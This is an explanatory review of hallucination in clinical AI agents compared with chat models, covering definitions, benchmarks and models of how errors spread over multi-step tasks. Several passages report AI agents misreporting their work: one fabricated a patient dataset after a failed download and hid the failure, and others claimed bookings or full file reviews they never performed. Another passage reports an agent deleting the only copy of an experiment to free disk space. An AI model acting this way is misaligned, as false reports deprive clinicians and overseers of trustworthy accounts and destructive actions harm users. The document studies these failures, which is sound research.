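# Hallucination in clinical AI agents: how errors spread across multi-step medical tasks, compared with chat models

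## What clinical agents are and what counts as a hallucination in them

A large language model is a program that continues text. In a chat model, someone types a medical question, the model returns an answer, and the reader decides what to do with it. A clinical agent combines the same kind of model with software that lets it query a patient's record, run calculators and, in some set-ups, place orders or write notes, one step after another until the task ends. Both kinds of system hallucinate, meaning that they present as fact something that their sources, the patient's record or medical knowledge do not support. Hallucination is a particular concern in agents because later steps, which may include writing a prescription, can rely on an earlier false statement.

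Ardic's short review *Clinical AI agents* (2026) distinguishes agents from older decision-support software by their ability to plan towards a goal, use tools and adapt their actions to intermediate results. Memory is optional. Ardic treats human oversight as a safeguard for deployment rather than a capability of the agent, so a system without a doctor's oversight is still a clinical agent.

### The agent loop

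*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 agent tasks adapted from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. Each task begins with an instruction that gives the model a role, a patient identifier, the current date, a list of requirements and the expected product, such as a management plan. The model may first generate working text, called a "thought". It then makes a tool call, which is a structured request to outside software, such as a request for all of the patient's kidney function results. The software runs the call and adds the result to a transcript. The model receives the whole transcript and repeats these steps until it gives a final answer or reaches a limit, which is 100 turns in this benchmark. The tasks took 27 tool calls on average.

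Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, write one step as a triple $u_t = (c_t, a_t, o_t)$ of thought, action and observation, where the observation is whatever the tool returned. The full sequence $\tau = (u_1, u_2, \ldots)$ is the trajectory. If $I$ stands for the instruction and $\pi$ for the model, the model's choice at step $t$ is

$$(c_t, a_t) \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid I, c_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, c_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

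where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn from" and everything to the right of the bar is input. The observations come from outside the model. The thoughts and actions are the model's own earlier output. All of it arrives as text in one transcript, so a laboratory value that the model made up in $c_3$ sits, at step 4, beside the values that the record server returned in $o_2$.

The record has its own state, $s_t$. The model never receives all of it, only what its queries return. Reading the record leaves the state unchanged, but a write action $a_t$ changes it to $s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$.

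For a chat model that answers a question $x$ with a text $y$, the notation simplifies to $y \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid x)$. In a long chat, the model's earlier replies become part of its input, so it can also build on its own mistakes. But a person reads each reply before sending the next message, and the record doesn't change until that person acts.

### What an agent can read and change

Most test environments connect the agent to an electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's database of results, notes, drugs and orders, through the Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR) standard. FHIR represents clinical information as typed, linked records, which the agent reads with GET requests and creates with POST requests. In *PhysicianBench*, the agent can read demographics, the problem list, laboratory results and vital signs, social history, medication orders, procedures, clinical notes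 and existing requests for tests or referrals. It can create medication orders, test and referral requests, appointments and messages to patients.

Other environments give agents different abilities. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) gives its agent 18 tools, of which nine read the record and only three write to it; most of the rest are for interviewing the patient. The chart-search agent in *PatientFlowSynth* (2026) cannot write to the record. It labels claims about one patient, such as that a vaccine was given at the last visit, as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or in conflict, and cites the entries that justify the label. By contrast, *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that talk to patients directly and can book appointments and handle prescriptions.

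Even when an agent writes to the record in a test, the record may not change. MedAgentBench, a widely used environment from 2025, has 300 tasks in ten families, five of which can involve a write. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) points out that the environment never forwards those writes to its record server. It checks that the request is well formed, then reports success. An agent that placed a wrong order and then reread the chart would not find the order there. PhysicianBench does execute writes, and its graders query the record afterwards.

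### From false sentences to unfaithful actions

Researchers first defined hallucination for text, where the output can contradict its source or add unsupported information. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, for example, a summarising tool changed a patient's "moderate" aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) to "severe". *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examines machine-written discharge instructions, defines hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. Such an addition counts even if it happens to be true of the patient, because the model had no basis for it.

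The source can also be wrong, and a faithful summary will then repeat the error. This is why *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* separates faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the instructions or the input, from factual ones, which contradict verifiable knowledge. It also describes "confabulations", which are both incorrect and arbitrary, so the same input yields a different answer on another run. Running the model twice can expose a confabulation, but not an error that the model repeats every time.

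Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, carried the idea of faithfulness over from sentences to actions. On their definition an agent hallucinates when its action is unfaithful to at least one of:

- the task instructions, as when the agent acts on a wish that the user never stated;
- the interaction history, as when it ignores the outcome of an earlier step;
- the current observation, as when it clicks a button that is not on the screen.

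They treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Suppose an agent correctly reads a low potassium result but orders too small a replacement dose because it has the dosing rule wrong. The order is wrong, but it is not a hallucination in their sense because the agent misread nothing. It would be a hallucination if the agent ordered a replacement when no potassium result had come back. They also class an action as wrong but not hallucinated when it results from flawed planning, or from a transcript so long that its early part no longer fits into the model's input.

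To measure this, they froze agent runs just before a decision at which hallucination was likely, asked each model for the next action, and had another model grade it as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The hallucination rate is the share of frozen situations $c$ in the set $C$ that earn the lowest score:

$$HR = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}[\text{Utility}(c) = 0]$$

The models, all from 2025 or earlier, had hallucination rates between about 26% and 44%. These rates don't represent ordinary work, because the researchers selected the situations for their risk, and none of the environments was medical. Rates also varied widely by type of situation. GPT-4o hallucinated in 59% of the situations where the user's goal was impossible to reach and in none of those with a distracting pop-up. Because each trial stops after one action, we can't tell from the results whether the agent would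 have corrected its error a step later or let it spread.

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a survey by Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), sorts agent hallucinations by the stage of the agent's loop at which they arise.

| Type | Stage | What goes wrong | A clinical example might be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Understanding the goal, dividing it up, planning | A plausible plan is illogical or unsupported | Planning to taper a drug that the patient does not take |
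| Execution | Choosing a tool and filling in its fields | The agent treats a step as done although the tool is unsuitable or the values are wrong, missing or invented | Running a dose calculator with a body weight that no record contains |
| Perception | Taking in results | The agent's version of a result departs from the real one | Taking a cancelled order for an active one |
| Memorization | Storing and retrieving earlier material | The agent relies on outdated, invented or mixed-up memories | Carrying over an allergy from another case |
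| Communication | Passing messages between agents | One agent passes on false information as reliable | Sending a guessed diagnosis to the agent that prescribes |

The survey's definition is much wider. It includes "fictitious or erroneous operations" that stem from overconfidence, so it counts a badly reasoned plan as a reasoning hallucination, while Zhang and colleagues would call it an ordinary error. The narrow definition is better for finding causes, since a model that ignores its input needs a different repair from one that lacks knowledge. The wide definition seems more useful for judging risk to patients, because the potassium order does the same harm whether it results from a hallucination in the narrow sense or an ordinary error.

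### Four forms in clinical work

Clinical agents can invent test results. *AgentClinic* is a simulated consultation in which a "doctor" agent questions a "patient" agent and requests tests from a third agent that holds the results. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) read the doctor agent's reasoning in such consultations and recorded a "test result assumption" wherever it produced values without requesting them. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent assigned to download a medical record failed to do so in the first two steps. At step 3 it made up a complete and medically plausible dataset, and at steps 7 and 8 it analysed those data and issued a recommendation without mentioning the failed download.

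*Assumed patient replies.* In the same consultations, Liu, Carrero and colleagues recorded cases where the agent asked the patient a question and then reasoned from an answer the patient never gave. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behavior outside medicine and suspect that training on open-ended dialogue encourages models to fill in the missing reply.

*Made-up tool arguments.* The body weight in the table would be a pure example. Vatanparvar and colleagues report a milder, related case in which an agent made a real call to a scheduling tool, which returned the closest free slot instead of the time the patient had requested. The agent confirmed the booking without comparing the two times.

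*False claims of completion.* One of the weaker agents in the same test, built on Qwen3-Next-80B, often reported booking an appointment or submitting a refill when it had run no tool. The strongest agents, including those built on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, never did this. A less obvious form appeared in *PhysicianBench*, where the most common failure in carrying out actions was to write the correct order in the note but never create it in the record. If the agent describes the order as already placed, the next clinician has no reason to place it.

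Researchers disagree about whether this last form is hallucination. Lin and colleagues include it in their definition of execution hallucinations. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) treats it separately as overclaiming, because a hallucination is checked against the input or world knowledge, and an overclaim against the agent's own log of tool calls. The log makes overclaims unusually easy to verify. Models newer than Qwen3-Next-80B did badly in the paper's tests, which used file reviews rather than medical tasks. Across twelve models, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 52.8% of those incomplete runs they explicitly claimed a full review. The strongest booking agents, by contrast, had a clean record. The likely reason is that a booking either has a tool call behind it or doesn't, whereas "I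 reviewed the chart" covers dozens of small reads, any of which an agent can skip.

### Why omissions usually get their own column

Reviewers can check a sentence for hallucination by looking for its support, but to find an omission they need a list of what should have been there and a judgment about which items matter. The discharge-instruction study, for example, counts only missing information that is clinically salient and necessary for safe care. Omissions are also so common that they would dominate a combined figure. In *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, a test of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, omissions made up 76.3% of all errors.

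The taxonomy in *Large language models in healthcare* counts "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination, because leaving out a contraindication may harm a patient as much as inventing a fact. Omissions are also harder to separate from hallucinations in agents, because a skipped query can lead to a false statement. *PatientFlowSynth* notes that a chart agent may claim that something is absent after an incomplete search. In a possible example from *PhysicianBench*, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 described a patient as not taking a proton pump inhibitor (a drug that reduces stomach acid), although the chart listed one, pantoprazole. The error began as an omission if the agent never retrieved the medication list, but if it did, the agent contradicted what it had read.

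Whether unmentioned gaps count as hallucinations can change which model looks best. In the incomplete file reviews of Smyth and colleagues, Grok-4.6 explicitly claimed full coverage in 9.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5 in 73.6%. Including runs in which the agent did not mention the gap brings both models to roughly 75%.

### How the definition moves the rate

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage of the term "hallucination". Some researchers apply it to any fluent falsehood. The strictest definitions, according to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), require misplaced confidence, so they would count a false "the patient is on a statin" but not a false "the patient may be on a statin". Most papers then report a single error rate that doesn't separate types of error. *A Unified Definition of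 Hallucination* (2025) questions what the claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" could mean under these conditions. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* did not pool the results of its 21 sources, partly because their definitions differed.

How a study categorizes errors also affects its hallucination rate, though to a lesser degree. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* sorts errors into inaccuracy, hallucination and clinical omission. It can therefore count a misstated clinical finding as an inaccuracy, while a study with a single category for all false content would count the same error as a hallucination.

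For agents, what counts as a hallucination also depends on which part of the trajectory is checked. *AgentHallu* calls a plausible-looking trajectory hallucinated if its final answer is wrong, and then searches for the step responsible. This test misses an invented blood result if the agent still reaches the right diagnosis, and it includes arithmetic slips that lead to a wrong answer. Liu, Carrero and colleagues instead counted inventions in the agent's reasoning, before a filter cleaned its output. OpenManus, an open-source agent system run on the 2025 model Llama 4, produced at least one invention in 97.2% of 214 simulated consultations. After the filter, an invention remained in 69.6%. The researchers label these consultations "impacted on diagnosis", but the label covers every invention that the filter failed to block, whether or not it altered the diagnosis. Accuracy did not differ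 significantly between affected and unaffected consultations, so wrong final answers would have been a poor measure of how often the agent made things up.

The unit of counting matters as much. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. *Application of Large Language Models in Complex Clinical Cases* instead gives the share of cases with at least one hallucinated item. If errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one hallucination at a rate of 1.47% per sentence ($1 - 0.9853^{30} \approx 0.36$). Rates per step and per trajectory differ in the same way when an agent takes 27 steps to finish a task.

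## The theoretical case: how one false statement can spread and when it dies out

A literature review, *Safety, Hallucination, and Failure Modes in Agentic Health AI* (2026), gives the usual reason for treating agents as riskier than chat models. A tool that answers one question "fails once" when it is wrong, whereas an agent may take dozens of dependent actions before anyone reviews them. The review asserts this without measuring it, and the argument bundles together four claims that could each be true or false separately:

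- later steps reuse the false statement as a premise;
- the statement can lead to a write action, such as a drug order;
- nobody reads the steps in between;
- the record stores the error, and later readers take it for a fact.

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, describes how an agent's beliefs lead to actions. The agent never observes the patient's condition directly. It keeps an estimate based on images, reports and tool outputs, and uses it to plan actions that its tools carry out. A false statement in the estimate can therefore lead to actions that affect the patient, just as a true one can.

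How easily a false statement reaches the patient depends on what the agent may do alone. Under what Zhu and colleagues call assisted autonomy, a clinician confirms every decision. Under cooperative autonomy, the agent divides up the task and runs tools by itself, but a clinician reviews its output before any clinical action. A fully autonomous agent would run the whole workflow and call a human only for exceptions, which no current system quite does. Unread steps are already a concern with cooperative agents, because the clinician may see only the final output of dozens of steps. Write actions, such as placing orders, are less of a concern at this level because a clinician reviews them before they affect the patient.

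### A kidney value that nobody looked up

Suppose a hospital patient needs an antibiotic that the kidneys clear from the blood, so weak kidneys call for a smaller dose. Doctors judge kidney function from the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. A value below 30 means severely reduced function. This patient's eGFR is 28, but the model never retrieves it and reports it as 85.

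| Stage | Clinical agent | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| False value | "eGFR 85" enters the transcript as working text | "With an eGFR of 85" appears in the reply |
| Dose | The agent passes 85 to a dose calculator, which returns the full dose | The reply recommends the full dose |
| Order | The agent creates an order for the full dose | None, unless the doctor writes one |
| Chart note | The agent writes "eGFR 85, full dose started" | None, unless the doctor copies the sentence |
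| Next reader | A night doctor, or another agent, who finds a note and an order that agree | The doctor who asked, and who may know the patient |

The calculator returns the right dose for a patient with an eGFR of 85, and the result looks like independent support for the plan. By the end, the chart contains an order and a note that agree with each other, but both rest on the same invented eGFR. In the chat reply, the number appears beside the recommendation, where a doctor who remembers the real value can catch the error. If the doctor doesn't remember it, the same wrong dose may follow.

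### Adding up the errors

The simplest model gives every step the same probability $p$ of introducing an error, whatever happened before. All $n$ steps are then correct with probability $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.02$, this comes to 33% for $n = 20$ and 42% for $n = 27$, the number of tool calls in an average PhysicianBench task. The 2% is an illustration, and the real rate will vary with the model and the task.

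The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the agent never corrects an error. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state both assumptions openly and turn the formula around, to ask how many steps $H$ a model can complete with a given chance of success $s$:

$$H \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A model that gets 98% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. At 99%, that rises to about 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues take this as good news, because a small gain in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun was more pessimistic in 2023, arguing that language models must go wrong on long outputs because every token (a word or part of one) carries some risk of error.

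In reply to LeCun's version, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that tokens are not equally risky. They draw on studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depended on distant context, and they propose

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Here the text has $n$ tokens, of which $k$ are key. A key token is wrong with probability $e_{\text{key}}$, and any other token with the much smaller probability $e_{\text{non}}$. If $k$ stops growing as the text gets longer and $e_{\text{non}}$ falls towards zero, reliability stops falling. The paper presents this as a synthesis of other people's findings. Nobody had yet measured $k$ and both error rates on the same benchmark.

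The idea carries over to agents fairly well. Perhaps three of 27 tool calls determine the dose, and if each has a 2% chance of error, at least one of the three would go wrong in only about 6% of tasks. But the request for the eGFR is one of those three. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves expect that after an error at a key point, the text that follows will fluently continue from the wrong premise. Their reply gives a reason to expect fewer serious errors, but not to expect that those errors won't spread.

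### When an error dies out

Now let an agent that carries an error recover from it with probability $r$ at each step, by correcting it or by no longer relying on it. If $x_t$ is the probability that step $t$ carries an error, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-r)\,x_t + p\,(1-x_t)$$

The first term covers errors that survive and the second covers new ones. The two processes balance when $x_{t+1} = x_t$, which gives a long-run share of

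$$x^* = \frac{p}{p+r}$$

With $p = 0.02$ and $r = 0.3$, the ceiling is about 6%, and an error lasts a little over three steps on average. An agent that starts without errors gets close to the ceiling within ten steps, and further steps make almost no difference. Without recovery, the ceiling is 100%.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived the same result in different notation. They tested it by asking eight older models the same questions over five rounds of self-correction. Accuracy followed the predicted curve and levelled off at the same point whether the first answers were good or bad. In each round, however, the model received only its latest answer. An agent's transcript keeps everything, including the reasoning that produced the error, so there is less reason to expect a constant $r$.

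The best evidence on whether 0.3 is a realistic value comes from outside medicine. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and bioinformatics, in which human annotators marked the first mistake (*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*). Agents still solved the task after that mistake in 30.5% of runs, and they never detected the mistake in 38.5%.

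The 30.5% describes whole runs, so it is not an estimate of $r$. If 20 steps remained after the mistake and recovery were equally likely at each, $r$ would be about 0.018, and the long-run share of steps carrying an error would be 53% instead of 6%. This conversion is rough and probably too pessimistic, since an agent can repair its first mistake and still fail for some other reason. But because the model's result depends so heavily on $r$, which nobody has measured in clinical work, it is not yet a reason for reassurance.

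Recovery also depends on feedback from the environment. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents mostly overlooked their own mistakes but often recovered anyway because this feedback exposed them. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but, without such feedback, stayed stuck. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, similarly reports that models relying only on their own judgment do not reliably correct their reasoning and sometimes make it worse, while external checks work better. The survey also relays a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to self-correct.

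A program with a wrong value in it may crash, but in the kidney example, the record server will accept a well-formed order for the full dose unless the hospital has added a dose check.

Recovery from an error also depends on the agent's design. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that chose one step at a time rarely recovered from early errors, while agents that first compared possible continuations recovered wherever the error fell. *LEAD* (2026) tackles the same problem in long puzzles by isolating steps while keeping enough nearby context to catch mistakes. Both methods worked in orderly, artificial settings. A developer could use either in a clinical agent, but looking ahead helps only if the agent can tell a good continuation from a bad one. With an eGFR of 85 in the transcript, the full dose looks like a good continuation.

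### When an error becomes an order

Suppose that at each step an uncorrected error triggers an irreversible action with probability $a$, gets corrected with probability $r$, and otherwise persists. The share of errors that end in an action is

$$a + (1-a-r)\,a + (1-a-r)^2 a + \dots = \frac{a}{a+r}$$

For $a = 0.1$ and $r = 0.3$ this is 25%. With the pessimistic $r$ of 0.018 it is 85%.

Recovery limits the share of steps that carry an error at any moment, but it cannot undo an irreversible action, so the risk of having taken one in error grows with the length of the run. With $p = 0.02$ and the same $a$ and $r$ as before, about 8% of 20-step runs and 38% of 100-step runs would include at least one such action. An agent that placed its only order at the last step would act on an error in about 6% of runs, however long they were, so the timing of orders matters a great deal. In a real task,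 $a$ is close to zero while the agent reads the chart and jumps when it starts placing orders.

Correcting a false value does not undo an order based on it, because the correction changes only the transcript and the order is in the record. If the agent finally retrieves the real eGFR and writes "the value is 28", the order remains until another write action cancels it. To repair the damage, the agent has to recognise that the order depended on the false value, cancel that order, place a new one and correct the note. Even then, the night doctor who has already read the note still has the wrong number in mind, and no tool call can undo a dose that a nurse has already given.

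*Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) notes that revising a decision in the agent's context does not reverse changes to the environment. It proposes rewinding the environment to an earlier state and letting the agent try again with what it has learned. That works in a simulator, and perhaps for an unsigned draft order, but not on a ward. An order is reversible until someone carries it out, so $a$ should count only orders that staff carry out before anyone cancels them.

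An agent can recover fully by the usual measure and still do permanent harm. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then completed its task, and the benchmark scored the run as solved.

### Do errors breed further errors?

The formulas so far use the same $p$ whether or not the transcript already contains an error. This assumption may be wrong, but it helps to separate two effects. In *inheritance*, a later step correctly uses a false value, as the dose calculator did. In *contagion*, one error makes new errors more likely.

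The classic study of how one false statement leads to others, *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), tested chat models. Zhang, Press and colleagues put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, such as whether a number is prime or whether a series of flights connects two cities. They chose questions they expected to be too hard to answer without intermediate work. Both models still answered yes or no in the first word more than 95% of the time, then tried to justify that answer. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. In a separate session, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

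When checked this way, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Most of these claims therefore came from the models fitting their explanations to an answer they had already given, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Prompting the models to think step by step cut the error rate sharply, but when GPT-4 still got the answer wrong, about 95% of its explanations contained a claim of this kind. These models are old and the questions were designed to elicit errors, so the percentages have little bearing on current systems. The mechanism is still relevant, and it can occur within a single reply, without tools or a long task.

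Sinha and colleagues tested whether one error leads to more over many turns. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they ran without reasoning text, was nearly perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns.

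Long inputs alone can reduce accuracy, so Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier errors from that of length by rewriting the models' previous replies to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more wrong totals a history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled length better, but wrong totals reduced the accuracy of even those with over 200 billion parameters. The researchers also read short annotations of failed runs from three ordinary agent benchmarks and estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning.

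"Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before each reply, did not show this effect. The Qwen3 thinking models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. This is the strongest evidence against contagion in current agents, most of which run on models of this type. But the score counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to whatever total it had before, even if that total was wrong. A total that goes wrong at turn 5 is still wrong at turn 6 after a correct addition. A model that resists contagion can therefore still inherit an error, and inheritance alone is enough to produce the wrong antibiotic dose.

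Attempts to fix self-conditioning had mixed results. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but then they ran out of room for text. The thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes when recalculating. Deleting older turns worked better, but a clinical agent can't simply do the same, because those turns may contain the patient's results.

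More recent work suggests that contagion can grow with model size, at least when the models' thinking mode is off. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from small open models against web searches. In answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 made an unsupported claim 39% of the time after a supported one and 60% of the time after an unsupported one. The ratio of the rate after an unsupported claim to the rate after a supported one rose from 1.08 in the smallest model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. Larger models made fewer false claims, but those claims clustered more. The model's uncertainty jumped at the first false claim and halved within one token, so warning systems that rely on it may miss the false claims that follow.

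In real agents, Rahman and colleagues found that a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. That figure combines the effects of inheritance, contagion and difficulty. A hard stretch of a task will produce several wrong steps in a row even if none of them causes the next.

Zhu and colleagues use the word "cascade" only for systems of several agents, where one agent's error becomes another's trusted input, and consider cascades absent from single models. This seems to underestimate the risk in single models, which also take their own earlier output as input. Errors can also weaken as work passes between models, as they did in some experiments with planted errors.

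### Does the risk rise or fall during a long task?

If one error made later errors much more likely, agents should become more likely to fail as a task went on. When errors are independent, accuracy declines smoothly as $(1-p)^n$, where $p$ is the chance of an error at each step and $n$ is the number of steps. When errors influence one another, accuracy can drop abruptly. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found such a drop at a certain length on repetitive tasks, and could reproduce it only by letting errors at different positions affect each other.

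The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents on realistic tasks face a constant risk of failure. Each agent would then have a half-life, measured by how long the task takes a human. Ord changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting a new analysis by Gus Hamilton in which a curve with declining risk fitted every model better than one with constant risk. On that reading, an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail from then on.

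*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a flattening success curve cannot establish that the risk of failure declines during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per step and the other half 0.1%, and these risks never change within a task. The overall success rate falls from 100% to 55% over the first 20 steps but only to 49% over the next 20, because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

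Repeated runs of the same task can help tell the two apart. Zhao compared the chance that one run succeeds with the chance that two runs both succeed, using public data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. He found no evidence that risk declines within a task. For five frontier models in the older of two data releases, he found evidence against a decline, given several assumptions that cannot be checked against the data. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human completion times.

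Even a clear result could mean either that errors compound or that tasks that take humans longer are disproportionately harder for agents. To test this, Zhao proposes running the same task many times at several lengths and inserting errors at known points. Until someone does this with clinical tasks, it is safest to treat constant risk as a convenient assumption.

### What would settle the main objections

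The best argument for agents may be that they can look facts up. A chat model without access to the record has no eGFR to read unless someone pastes it in. An agent can request the value, and if it usually does, its $p$ may be so low that the extra steps hardly matter. By the formula, an agent that takes 20 steps without recovery has to keep its error rate per step below about 0.5% to do better than a chat model that gives a false answer 10% of the time. Researchers could test whether agents manage this by giving the same model the same patients with and without tools, and counting false statements and wrong orders in both conditions. They would need to include cases where the record has no recent eGFR, since the lookup fails there and the model is most likely to make up a value.

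Extra steps also give the agent more chances to notice a mistake, and some mistakes never matter, like the invented findings that did not significantly lower accuracy in the consultations studied by Liu, Carrero and colleagues. Researchers can measure $r$, the quantity in dispute, by inserting the false eGFR at a known step, repeating the run many times and recording how many steps pass before the agent abandons the false value. They should also record whether the order came before the correction. A test that scores only the agent's final explanation would count a late correction as a success even if the patient had already received the full dose.

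Patients and doctors act on chat answers too, so a fair comparison should consider how errors from each kind of system lead to action. In the illustration above, a quarter of the agent's errors ended in an irreversible action. A chat model would be just as dangerous per error if its readers acted on a quarter of its false statements. It could be more dangerous for someone who changes a dose alone at home, because a pharmacist and a nurse may still check an agent's order in a hospital. Settling this would require tracing known false statements from both kinds of system to what people did, and weighing the harm as well as counting the cases.

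Such a study would also have to continue after the first decision. A patient acting on a chat answer usually affects one person, once, but the next doctor, the next agent and the next model that summarizes the notes may each copy a false eGFR from the chart. A hospital could use the edit history of its records to measure how often that happens and how long the false value survives before someone checks it against the laboratory result.

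## Single-answer hallucination tests across task types

Comparing agents with chat models requires a value for $p$, the chance that a step introduces an error. Single-answer tests, which give a model one question and score only the reply, have come closest to measuring it. Researchers developed these tests for chat models and later gave them to clinical agents.

### What counts as a correct reply

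In *REFLECTOOL*, Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) warned that hallucinations in clinical agents could lead to "severe medical accidents". They built Clinical Agent Bench, a set of 18 tasks, four of which test for hallucination. One reuses the reasoning questions from Med-HALT, a 2023 benchmark drawn from medical exams in several countries. The other three apply a similar idea to images, databases and long records.

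| Test | What the agent receives | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| MedHalt-Rht | An exam question with a suggested answer, with no correct option, or with nonsensical content | Judge the suggestion properly, choose "none of the above", or recognise the nonsense |
| MedVQA-Halt | A medical image with a fake question, no correct option, or the wrong image | Recognise that the question has no valid answer |
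| EHR-Halt | One of 1,032 questions that the patient database cannot answer | Write a correct query and return the empty result |
| LongHalt | A question about a long patient record from which the researchers left out the relevant note | Refuse to answer |

The agent could take up to 15 steps per question, but only its final output affected the score. Its tools could search the medical literature, describe images, do calculations and query databases. None placed orders or wrote notes, so the accidents Liao and colleagues had in mind could not happen in the test.

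A useless model that refused every question would get full marks on LongHalt, so readers need to consider its scores alongside those for similar questions that have an answer. Clinical Agent Bench includes such questions among its other tasks.

### The same model with and without tools

Liao and colleagues ran Qwen2-72B, an open model from 2024, in several set-ups. In the simplest, it replied directly, as a chat model would. As an agent without tools, it could plan and write out its working before replying. The standard agent with tools could also use the search, image and database software. The table gives scores as percentages, and those for answerable database questions are averages over three sets.

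| Questions | Direct reply | Agent without tools | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exam questions (MedQA) | 71.25 | 72.51 | 72.43 |
| MedHalt-Rht | 31.56 | 57.11 | 56.89 |
| Answerable database questions | 30.69 | 22.67 | 33.10 |
| EHR-Halt | 31.30 | 40.79 | 55.78 |
| Long records, relevant note included | 79.75 | 81.00 | 62.75 |
| LongHalt | 58.50 | 70.75 | 58.50 |
| MedVQA-Halt | not taken | not taken | 24.75 |

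Tools barely changed Qwen2-72B's average trustworthiness score on the three hallucination tests it took both with and without them, from 56.22 without tools to 57.06 with them. The published average falls from 56.22 to 48.98 because the figure with tools includes a fourth test, MedVQA-Halt, on which the agent scored 24.75. Qwen2-72B skipped that test without tools because it cannot process images.

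Although the average stayed flat, tools raised the EHR-Halt score by 15 points and lowered the LongHalt score by 12. In both cases, the score on answerable questions moved in the same direction. The retrieval tool, which splits a long file into chunks and returns only some of them, is a likelier cause of the LongHalt drop than a greater willingness to guess. More guessing alone should not have lowered the agent's score on long records that did contain the answer, but it lost 18 points on those. The smaller Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern on long records, falling from 65.75 to 41.50 on answerable questions and from 57.00 to 48.75 on LongHalt.

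The gain on EHR-Halt is harder to interpret. A query of the wrong table can also return nothing, and with tools the agent answered only a third of the answerable database questions correctly. If the scoring program accepted any empty result, some of the 55.78% may have come from incorrect queries.

The agent had to rely on other models to describe images. One of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, scored 23.44 on MedVQA-Halt when tested alone, close to the agent's 24.75. The agent may have reasoned from false image descriptions, in which case errors would have spread from a tool to the model using it. The similar scores can't establish this, because the agent and the tool could have failed on different questions.

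These results give little evidence that agents start out with more false statements than chat models. Qwen2-72B averaged 40.45 on the three text tests when replying directly, well below either agent version. Its score on ordinary exam questions was almost the same in all three set-ups, so the difference on MedHalt-Rht had little to do with medical knowledge. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the direct version, because only the agents received a worked example of how to solve a task.

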